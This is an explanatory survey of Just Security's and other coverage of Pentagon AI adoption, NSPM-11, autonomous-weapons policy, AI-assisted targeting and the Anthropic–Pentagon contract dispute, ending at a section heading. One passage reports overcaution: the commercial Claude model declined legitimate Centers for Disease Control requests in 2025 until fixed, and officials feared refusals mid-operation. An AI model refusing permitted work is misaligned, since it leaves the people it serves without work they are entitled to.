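# Just Security's coverage of Pentagon AI adoption, procurement and frontier lab contracts

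## Just Security and the rules for adopting AI in US national security agencies

Just Security is an online journal of national security law and policy at New York University School of Law's Reiss Center on Law and Security, edited by Tess Bridgeman and Ryan Goodman. It publishes law professors, former government lawyers and intelligence officials, and advocates from civil liberties groups. These contributors often disagree, and the journal takes no single line. Many have written about how the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) and the intelligence agencies adopt artificial intelligence, including how they buy it, which uses should be off limits, and who should oversee it. The subject became much more heated in 2026, when President Trump replaced the government's main rules for national security AI and the Pentagon fell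 out with Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers.

Just Security's AI archive begins in 2020 and held well over a hundred articles by November 2026. The editors set up an initiative for this work in January 2025. Bridgeman and Goodman (2025) named Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, as its first director in *Announcing Just Security’s Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies Initiative*. The initiative opened with a speaker series, run with Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, to bring together officials, company leaders and academics.

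Just Security has published little about the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), the Pentagon office that promotes AI, and no title in its archive names the office. The journal's *Department of Defense (DoD)* page listed 373 articles in 2026, and the newest dozen dealt mostly with the Guantanamo trials and the war with Iran. Titles are an imperfect guide to contents, but the journal has plainly covered the rules for AI more than the office that buys it. Readers have to turn to the Pentagon and the trade press for information about the office itself.

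### The CDAO and the 2025 awards

The CDAO began full operations on June 1, 2022, about six months after Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced it. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s AI, data office fully operational as leadership posts filled* (2022), the office absorbed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service, the chief data officer and a data platform called Advana. Its job is to steer AI policy across the department and speed up adoption. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, Hicks had it report directly to the deputy secretary because she wanted an "empowered" office.

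In 2025 the Pentagon moved the office down a level, under its research and engineering chief, which puzzled some supporters of faster adoption. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* called the move "head-scratching" because it treats working tools as research projects. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting second-in-command, however, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the office could now move more quickly. Usage figures give him some support. CDAO's *Organization* page reports a million users and nearly 40 million prompts on GenAI.mil, the department's portal for generative AI. In September 2026 the office's chief, Cameron Stanley, said that the Maven Smart System, an AI-powered command-and-control system, had replaced "six, eight, ten" older ones, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything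 app* (2026) reports that every combatant command uses it. These figures come from the office itself, though, and they measure use rather than how well the tools work.

On July 14, 2025, CDAO (2025) announced the office's best-known purchase, a set of awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These are frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The government could spend up to $200 million under each award but did not commit to spending that much. The companies were to build "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of tasks with some independence. The CDAO used its own contracting authority and described the department's approach as "commercial-first", meaning that it buys and adapts what industry already sells. It also presented the awards as proof that defense acquisition can keep pace with the technology.

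### What the journal's authors wanted before 2024

Four years earlier, in Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence in the Intelligence Community* (September 2021), Corin Stone had explained why it usually could not. Stone held senior posts at the National Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, where she led AI initiatives until 2020, according to the biography in *AI and the IC*, a reprint of her Just Security work. Her article covers the intelligence agencies, many of which are part of the Pentagon, and they follow the government's standard budget cycle.

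That cycle takes three years, and an agency has to set its requirements at the start. Congress provides the money in separate categories (research, development, procurement, sustainment), and officials cannot easily move funds between them. Most of the money expires at the end of the fiscal year. The agency then writes a detailed statement of work and holds the contractor to it for years. Stone thought this reasonable for a satellite. With AI, the requirement is out of date before delivery, and the same software moves back and forth between research and use. The timing of breakthroughs also doesn't follow the fiscal year, so a program can lose money because it rightly waited to spend it.

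Stone suggested that agencies write statements of objectives, which set the goal and leave the method to the company. To speed up deals, Congress could give the intelligence agencies "other transaction" authority, which operates outside ordinary procurement law, and a simplified process for buying commercial products worth up to $100 million. It could also fund software through a single appropriation, as a Pentagon pilot already did, and make AI funding available for more than one year. Stone also saw a problem with incentives, because agencies judged their acquisition officers mainly on how much money they had committed by year's end, whether or not the projects succeeded.

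Stone recognized that the rules protect public money even though they slow purchasing. She wanted a risk framework and a revised form of congressional oversight to provide some of that protection as buying sped up. Her article offers a practitioner's diagnosis but no example of an AI purchase that these rules delayed, so it is hard to tell which rule causes the most delay.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and the draft guidance that followed it set baseline duties for federal agencies, such as independent testing, steps against discrimination and some recourse for people harmed, but both largely exempted national security systems. In Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*, from December 2023, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union called this two-tier approach a mistake. They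 cited a $3.4 million Department of Homeland Security contract for algorithms to score social media accounts for "pro-terrorist" sympathies, and a 2017 finding by the department's inspector general that five pilot programs for social media monitoring had run without any measurement of whether they worked. They wanted one baseline for the whole government, with narrow and public exceptions.

They followed this with two articles in April 2024, while the White House was drafting separate rules for national security. Just Security's *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence* lists what those rules should make public: criteria for what counts as a "national security system", inventories of such systems, declassified summaries and annual reports. One example is an FBI system that uses AI to score incoming tips. The FBI had published a privacy assessment of that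 system that didn't mention AI.

The other article, Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, argues for an independent overseer modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress set up to review counterterrorism programs after the September 11 attacks. Patel and Toomey acknowledge the model's weaknesses. At the end of 2023 the board had a budget of $12.3 million and 25 staff, one of them identified as a technologist. It had issued eight public reports on counterterrorism programs since its creation. They want a full-time body with access to training data and models, and with the power to recommend that an agency stop using a system. But nearly all their evidence concerns the FBI and Homeland Security. They also favor notifying the affected person, which suits a watchlist better than a military target list.

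Later discussion kept returning to the "double black box," an idea from Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, from August 2024, the outer box is official secrecy: extensive classification, deferential judges, and congressional committees with thin staffs. The inner box is the AI model, whose reasoning even its programmers generally cannot follow. When agencies use such a model in secret, outsiders cannot see the decision, and the insiders who made it cannot fully explain it. Deeks proposed a statute for high-risk national security AI, modeled on the law that governs covert action, or, failing that, a requirement to report to Congress. She also wanted several agencies to review high-risk tools together, as they had reviewed targeted killings under past administrations.

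Deeks also suggested, less obviously, that allies, state governments and technology companies could act as checks. They have some leverage because they hold expertise or infrastructure that the executive needs. She developed the argument in a book, which Patel (2025) called timely in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*.

### The 2024 AI memorandum

On October 24, 2024, the Biden White House released its National Security Memorandum on AI and a companion framework for managing risk. Just Security published reactions from nine experts the next day. A few praised the administration's treatment of "high impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that could seriously endanger national security, rights or safety. Agencies using such systems would have to check the quality of the data, test the system, reduce bias, train staff and keep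 monitoring the results.

Of the four people who examined these safeguards most closely, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had worked in Biden's science office, was the most positive. Asked in effect whether the documents meaningfully limited security agencies, he answered "kind of, maybe", but he thought they went well beyond what anyone had required of the administration. He liked that there was a list of prohibited uses, and he preferred the framework to the memorandum because officials could amend it more easily as the technology changed.

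Rosen saw the main gain in common procedures, since agencies had until then worked from a patchwork of their own rules. She objected to the waivers, which let an agency set the safeguards aside when its mission required it. The intelligence agencies would run that process themselves, with no external board to review the results, which she called "grading its own homework." Deeks found that the memorandum contained a good deal on legality and accountability but didn't require officials to justify themselves to anyone outside the executive branch, and it included no duty to report to Congress. She also noted that each agency would still apply the shared rules alone. She wanted the National Security Council to lead a joint review of high-impact operations, with a high bar for any waiver.

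Patel focused on how the safeguards might fail in practice. The framework barred agencies from using AI to target a person based "solely" on the exercise of constitutional rights, but Patel argued that an agency can nearly always find a second reason. Toomey made the same point and added that people harmed by a system would get neither notice nor redress. Patel also doubted that internal civil liberties offices could restrain their own agencies, given the record at Homeland Security.

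Deeks and Rosen wrote about the framework as something still to come, whereas Patel was already discussing its contents, including the rules for waivers. She wrote that an agency's chief AI officer granted waivers, the national security adviser received reports of them, and the total number had to be made public. Whether outsiders would also learn the reasons for the waivers depended on annual reports, which in her experience agencies tended to sanitize.

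Some wanted tighter rules, but Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that the lists of prohibited and high-impact uses could hold back the United States while China ignored such limits. He and Patel both said a new administration might discard the rules entirely.

### What NSPM-11 changed

A little over nineteen months later, on June 5, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". He justified this by saying that earlier administrations had slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and let the government become dependent on single vendors, and that competitors were deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties.

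The memorandum's new policy has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Agencies must make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay" and, within 120 days, revise their procurement so they can quickly take on models from several vendors. They must make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval. Commanders and agency heads are accountable for lawful use. Trump also ordered new policies within 90 days, including a revised Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons.

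The strictest provision requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars, even where the company is only a subcontractor. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year and must report it to the White House within 30 days. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said the provision "comes from the Anthropic dispute". In the same article, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement specialist at George Washington University, saw a broader worry about reliance on single suppliers and said she was waiting to see what the policy would look like in a contract clause.

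The stated concern about vendors has some basis. The CDAO had spread its 2025 awards over four companies, but Anthropic's Claude was the first commercial language model cleared for classified networks, and replacing it there was not simple. The complaint about bureaucracy is weaker as a case against the 2024 memorandum, because the delays Stone described in 2021 predate it. Those delays come largely from the budget cycle and how Congress appropriates money, and a president cannot change appropriations law by memorandum.

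Readers of NSPM-11 disagree about how much it changes. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write the Biden-era policies, sees more continuity than change. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), he argues that human responsibility through the chain of command is the right principle and that both administrations share it, but he questions whether this White House will honor it. He is right about the principles, but the 2024 documents also turned principles into named uses and minimum practices, and the public text of NSPM-11 contains no such list. It leaves the detail to a governance policy due on September 3, 2026, and to a classified annex.

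Trump took a substantive step on testing by directing agencies to develop standard test methods and a test range. But the Brennan Center found, in a report on the business of military AI, that the Pentagon had sharply cut its department-wide work on evaluating major weapons and assessing civilian harm. Shanahan, who favors moving fast, told Breaking Defense that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen".

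### The 2024 objections after NSPM-11

The two complaints about outside scrutiny apply at least as strongly as before. The White House memorandum does not contain the word "Congress" and creates no external overseer, and the reports it calls for go to presidential advisers and other executive officials. Accountability that runs up the chain of command ends with the president, so the answer to Deeks's question about who outside the executive gets to hear the justification is the same as in 2024. A classified annex also adds to the outer of her two boxes. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Horowitz disagree on much else, but both want Congress to step in. Nguyen would have it write the main safeguards into law.

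The 2024 waivers let an agency use a risky system without the required safeguards, while those in NSPM-11 let an agency keep using a disfavored company it would otherwise have to drop. The old objection to waivers has lapsed only because the safeguards ended along with the framework. The new waivers are limited to one year and require the agency head's personal signature, which are stricter terms than Patel reported for the old ones, but the White House does not have to publish how many it receives.

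Trump's memorandum forbids using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". It drops the word "solely" but leaves the gap that Patel and Toomey found, because monitoring someone partly because of their speech is not censorship, and a ban on unlawful surveillance forbids only what is already illegal. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's language on rights as lip service.

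Under one clause, however, the new governance policy should "maximize consistency" with the rules for civilian agencies, "to the extent appropriate". In 2023, Patel and Toomey had asked for a single baseline for the whole government. If officials take the clause seriously, they could restore some of the lost safeguards, though only in the form the civilian rules now have, and the qualifier leaves them plenty of room to decline.

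The largest change concerns the leverage of technology companies, a check that few of the 2024 experts discussed. Deeks had counted these companies among the parties that could restrain a secretive executive, since the government needs what they make. NSPM-11 treats that leverage as a danger to the troops who depend on the systems. There is a serious argument for this view, since no voter chose these companies and a model that its maker can switch off in wartime is a real vulnerability. But the memorandum creates no new role for Congress or an outside board, so it weakens one of the few remaining outside checks without replacing it.

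## Autonomous weapons: Directive 3000.09 and the Replicator initiative

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The department first issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023 with the approval of Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary. Seven months later Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, though many people believe it does, and it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. It classifies weapons mainly by whether a person or the weapon chooses the target, and it requires senior officials to approve some of them.

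### How the directive works

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." This includes weapons that an operator can monitor and stop, which the directive calls "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and guide the munition, as long as the operator decides what to hit.

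The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it came out, referred to a "human operator". The 2023 version drops the word "human", but this changes little because the new glossary defines an operator as a person. In the Pentagon's announcement, carried in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), officials said the core of the policy was unchanged and attributed the update to new technology, a reorganized department and a different security environment. The new text also sets up a working group to support the reviewers, applies the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI, and directs the CDAO to issue guidance on testing AI in weapons.

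Directive 3000.09 requires all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive doesn't define that phrase, but its other requirements give it some content. A weapon must finish its attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. The military services must also test weapons under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and train the people who will use them.

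An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve fielding. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. A later version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from what the officials approved.

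Some weapons skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic attack.

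Except in the case of semi-autonomous weapons, these exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. Exempt weapons must still meet the rules on testing, training and human judgment. In cases of "urgent military need", the senior reviewers can ask the deputy secretary to waive their review. The waiver paragraph doesn't define urgency or set a time limit. It lifts only the senior review, and the duties to test the weapon and examine its legality remain.

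### Three weapons compared

If an operator picks out a particular enemy tank and fires a missile that homes in on it, the missile is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. This holds even if the missile locks on only after launch, provided the crew uses tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen tank.

A warship's gun that detects and shoots down incoming missiles by itself is an autonomous weapon because it selects its own targets, even when a sailor is watching and ready to stop it. It is exempt from the review because it is supervised, fires only at materiel and defends a ship with people aboard. It would lose the exemption if the navy also meant it to fire at people.

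The last case is a munition that circles over an area, searches for any tank of a certain model and attacks the one it finds. The operator has chosen a type of target, which the glossary expressly excludes from the meaning of "specific target group". The munition is therefore autonomous and needs both approvals, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver. Giving an operator an abort button would make it operator-supervised but wouldn't exempt it, because it isn't defending anything. The military may field it once the officials approve it.

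Noah Tan overstates the policy in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) when he writes that, on a natural reading, the directive means the US military does not currently authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapons. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, and outsiders don't see the reviews that determine whether any have been authorized. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the policy to particular weapons. Tan himself notes that the Pentagon has not directly said that it isn't deploying offensive, fully autonomous weapons.

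### Tan's case for an update

Tan mainly argues that the directive's categories are sound but need more precise definitions. Officials, companies and campaigners use terms such as "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "meaningful human control" interchangeably, although some describe what a machine can do and others describe what a military allows. His best example is Anduril's Altius drone, which the company markets with an operator "on the loop" who supervises and can intervene. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator still has to approve each attack. The drone could plausibly count as autonomous, but it appears to be operated as a semi-autonomous weapon. Tan concludes that whether a weapon is autonomous depends partly on the choice to let it act alone.

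Directive 3000.09 already requires senior review of a weapon that has both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and commanders need approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in ways that fall outside its exemption. The Pentagon therefore can't avoid the review by promising to keep a person in the loop if it also intends the weapon to have an autonomous mode. But much depends on the word "intended", because the directive leaves it unclear how reviewers should treat software that could select targets when no one has declared an intention to use it that way.

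Tan would also like the Pentagon to say how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be. He infers from its examples ("a particular formation of enemy tanks") that a category like "any armored vehicle" would be too broad. The glossary settles that point, as the case of the circling munition shows, but it doesn't settle his harder example. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt them down one by one. The rule about matching the commander's intentions gives a partial answer, since a swarm that can't attack the group the commander meant must stop or get operator input. But the rule helps little if the commander never considered whether the order covered tanks that had moved, and jamming may make it impossible to get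 that input.

His other proposal concerns AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation, which the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare". Tan doubts that the present categories cover them. He is right, and this gap is larger than the one about tank formations. The directive doesn't apply to systems that are not weapons, and a semi-autonomous weapon may rely on software that cues possible targets to an operator. A program can therefore propose hundreds of targets to a person while every missile involved still counts as semi-autonomous. Closing this gap would take more than clearer definitions, so "an update and not an overhaul" may understate what Tan is asking for.

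### Where the human judgment is

Lena Trabucco, writing in Just Security in October 2025, describes human judgment as present throughout a weapon's design and use. Much in the directive supports this view. Engineers decide what the sensors will recognize and when the weapon aborts, testers decide whether it is reliable enough, lawyers and senior officials decide whether to approve it, and a commander decides when and where to send it. On this account, asking whether a human was "in the loop" at the moment of firing leaves out most of the judgments people made.

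Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) starts from a different concern, the loss of "meaningful human control" over decisions about the use of force, which the group has worked on for more than a decade. The group wants binding international rules and has criticized the directive as a poor substitute. Its concern applies to the circling munition. Dozens of people may have exercised judgment over that weapon in the preceding years, but no one has looked at the particular tank it attacks or at what is nearby. Trabucco's account explains how people can remain responsible for such an attack, but it doesn't show that anyone made a decision about the particular target.

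Defenders of the directive, including the defense analyst Lauren Kahn, can reply that it sets requirements people can check, and that "meaningful human control" is no more precise than "appropriate levels of human judgment". Tan finds both phrases ambiguous. He also cites a 2016 US statement at the United Nations that the right level of judgment varies with the setting, which is plainly true of a ship's gun that has seconds to stop a missile. The defenders have the better argument about wording. Human Rights Watch has a stronger case about enforcement, because the directive is an internal policy. One official can waive its senior review, and the department can rewrite it whenever the president or the secretary wishes.

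### The revision

In NSPM-11, the White House ordered a directive that ensures "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, with a review every year afterward. The passage doesn't mention human judgment, so it doesn't require the Pentagon to keep or drop the existing standard. A week later, on June 12, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the danger a rapid update would pose to US troops, allies and partners. He asked what the department would do to reduce the risks if it sped up fielding, cut testing short or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment.

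The deadline was September 3, 2026, but no report of a revised directive had surfaced by early December. The Pentagon may have finished one without announcing it, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or what it changed. Tan's suggestions and Gallego's questions have had no public answer.

The Pentagon has been more open about its plans for building drones. On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the officials setting it up want it to reach initial operating capability by October 1, 2027. A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress, but the officials add in their memo that the secretary can delegate his existing authorities if legislation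 doesn't come.

### Replicator

The new command takes on a problem that Replicator was supposed to help solve. When Hicks announced the initiative in August 2023, she set a goal of fielding "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems on land, at sea and in the air within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. The systems were meant to offset China's advantage in numbers and to be cheap enough that commanders could risk losing them. Press reports at the time of the deadline put deliveries in the hundreds. The Pentagon kept many details secret, so the exact count is hard to establish, but by those reports Replicator fell far short of its goal. The Trump administration then moved the work to a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

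Replicator should also be judged on whether it helped the Pentagon learn to buy drones faster, which was part of its purpose. The evidence is mixed at best. Three years after Hicks's speech, Vincent describes technical and structural challenges that have held back the adoption of affordable drones in large numbers.

Replicator's "thousands of autonomous systems" did not mean thousands of autonomous weapons as the directive defines them, and some of the systems were not weapons at all. One of the weapons the Pentagon named for the initiative was the Switchblade 600, a small munition that flies around until it has a target. Tan writes that in earlier versions, human operators did most of the piloting and gave up control only in the final dive. A Switchblade used that way is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review.

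Just Security paid the Replicator initiative little attention and didn't report what the money bought. Brianna Rosen's *AI and the Future of Drone Warfare*, from October 2023, opens with Replicator as a sign that drone warfare was entering a new phase, but calls it the tip of the iceberg and turns to the AI that helps people decide whom to strike. Tan discusses several American drones but doesn't mention Replicator.

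### Protecting civilians from AI-assisted targeting

Rosen's subject remains relevant. In a sworn declaration filed in June 2026 in a lawsuit against xAI, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that the company's Grok model had contributed to work in the Maven Smart System. During the Iran war, that work helped the military send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours", an average of about one target every three minutes. Many teams work in parallel, so the average isn't a measure of how long anyone spent on each target, but the pace makes that question important. Hegseth has told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Legal experts told CNN that the speed of AI raises the question of when, and how often, a person needs to be involved.

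Chris Rogers used to work at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, set up in 2023 to help the military avoid and respond to civilian harm. In Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI*, he argues that limits on dangerous uses of AI are necessary but not enough. The Pentagon's 2026 budget put more than $13 billion into AI, but he could find no program in it for protecting civilians or complying with the law of war. He reasons that militaries end up with the capabilities they pay for, and suggests tools that would estimate how a strike on a power station might affect hospitals and water supplies, keep no-strike lists current, and speed up the assessment of harm after an attack.

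These proposals are sensible, but their main difficulty, as he admits, is that militaries collect far less data about civilians than about enemies. Commanders can also ignore good information. On the first day of the war, a US strike hit a girls' school in Minab, reportedly killing more than 100 children. Later reporting indicated that commanders had bypassed warnings that their intelligence was out of date. A better warning system might not have helped there, and no one has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error.

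Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), by Sarah Wilbanks of the Center for Civilians in Conflict and John Ramming Chappell, compares six Senate bills from May and June 2026. Most would require some form of human control, operator training, and testing, but none fully defines "meaningful human control". Mark Kelly's bill comes closest, because it would require commanders and operators to understand the setting in which they use a weapon. Adam Schiff's would require tests with a realistic civilian presence. A bill from Kelly and Tom Cotton would require the Pentagon to study whether working with AI erodes people's skills, which the other bills mostly don't address.

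Elissa Slotkin's bill has the most concrete test, requiring that an AI system involved in the use of force make errors at no higher a rate than trained human operators. Maven would have failed that test in early trials, when Wilbanks and Chappell report that it identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts, and only 30 percent of the time in snow. But a system that matched human accuracy could still do more damage overall, because the same error rate across ten times as many targets means ten times as many mistakes. The US reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, ten times what it could process before Maven.

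In a related objection, Wilbanks and Chappell doubt that an operator's approval amounts to control if the operator has to check hundreds of recommendations in a hurry, or sees only the final output and none of the assumptions behind it. They want the Pentagon to test such systems for their ability to detect civilians as well as for technical accuracy. Such testing is a better answer than insisting on a human in the loop, and it would cover the targeting software that the directive leaves out.

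Over the summer, a Senate panel backed rules on military AI (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Lawmakers may need to learn more about current practice before they can write such rules well. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, listed questions that members should ask defense officials about how the department uses AI in targeting and what protections it has against civilian harm.

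## Frontier AI contracts, "any lawful use" and the surveillance of Americans

Maven and other Pentagon AI tools rely on models owned by private companies, which can set conditions on how the models are used. In fall 2025 the Pentagon began pressing Anthropic to accept "any lawful use", a contract term that lets the department use a model for any lawful purpose without further limits from the vendor. Anthropic refused in February 2026 because it wanted to keep its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Faiza Patel, Ryan Goodman and Andrew Weissmann wrote about the surveillance limit in Just Security. The hard question there is how much of the surveillance Anthropic feared is already legal.

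### How Claude reached classified networks

Defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. It reached the Pentagon's classified networks through Palantir, the data analytics company that runs the Maven Smart System, and for a time it was the only frontier model available there. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the lawsuit that followed the dispute, sets out the undisputed facts of the arrangement. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The department's security agency gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

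The partners agreed to a looser usage policy than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and depended on the Pentagon and its contractors to follow them. It couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after handing it over.

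### What the 2025 contracts required

The CDAO's July 2025 awards to four developers were a separate arrangement. The Intercept sued for the records and received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. It described them in September 2026 in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". They also agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, join tabletop exercises and forecast the risks of coming models. In return, they could receive test data and briefings on military missions and threats.

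Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products. The objection is fair if the Pentagon relies on the companies' forecasts instead of independent testing, but the released pages don't establish whether it does.

Two of the documents indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimize how often its model refused military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI both said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such term. The drafts are evidence, at most, of what the Pentagon wanted at some point. An amended OpenAI contract dated February 27, 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands. The government completely redacted the contract's section on "System Oversight". The Google and xAI papers contain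 no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, which may include one.

### The negotiations with Anthropic

The Pentagon made its demand while the two sides were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the demand general policy. In that day's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The procurement specialist Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, traces the conflict to this strategy, but by the court's account the Pentagon had made the same demand of Anthropic months earlier.

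Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon worsened after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in early January. Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, took it as a warning. According to Fortune (2026), he worried that the software might go down or refuse a request during the next operation and leave troops at risk. Anthropic had no switch to turn Claude off, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that he did not object to its use in the raid. A refusal is a more realistic worry, because a model can decline a request without anyone at the company intervening. The commercial version of Claude declined requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

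Anthropic had different reasons for its two limits. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, his public refusal of February 26, that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense but that today's models were too unreliable to power them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable. That objection could lapse as models and oversight improve. His objection to surveillance was mainly about the law, which lets the government buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life, a problem that better models would make worse.

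In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI use*, Michael replied that Congress writes the surveillance laws and agencies follow them, and that letting one company set policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed" would not be democratic. He offered to acknowledge the existing surveillance laws and the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policies in writing, and he invited Anthropic to join the military's AI ethics board. But he would not put a ban on either use in writing, and said in CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud* that law and policy already barred both. Anthropic answered that the new wording came with "legalese" that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will.

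Michael was wrong that his department's policy already rules out autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials approve weapons that select their own targets. He also argued that a person might be too slow to stop a hypersonic missile with 90 seconds to spare. That is a reason to keep autonomous weapons as an option, which is hard to reconcile with his claim about the policy. Whether his claim about surveillance is correct depends on how "surveillance" is defined.

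At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Amodei refused on February 26, and the administration then moved to cut Anthropic off.

### OpenAI's agreement and the May deals

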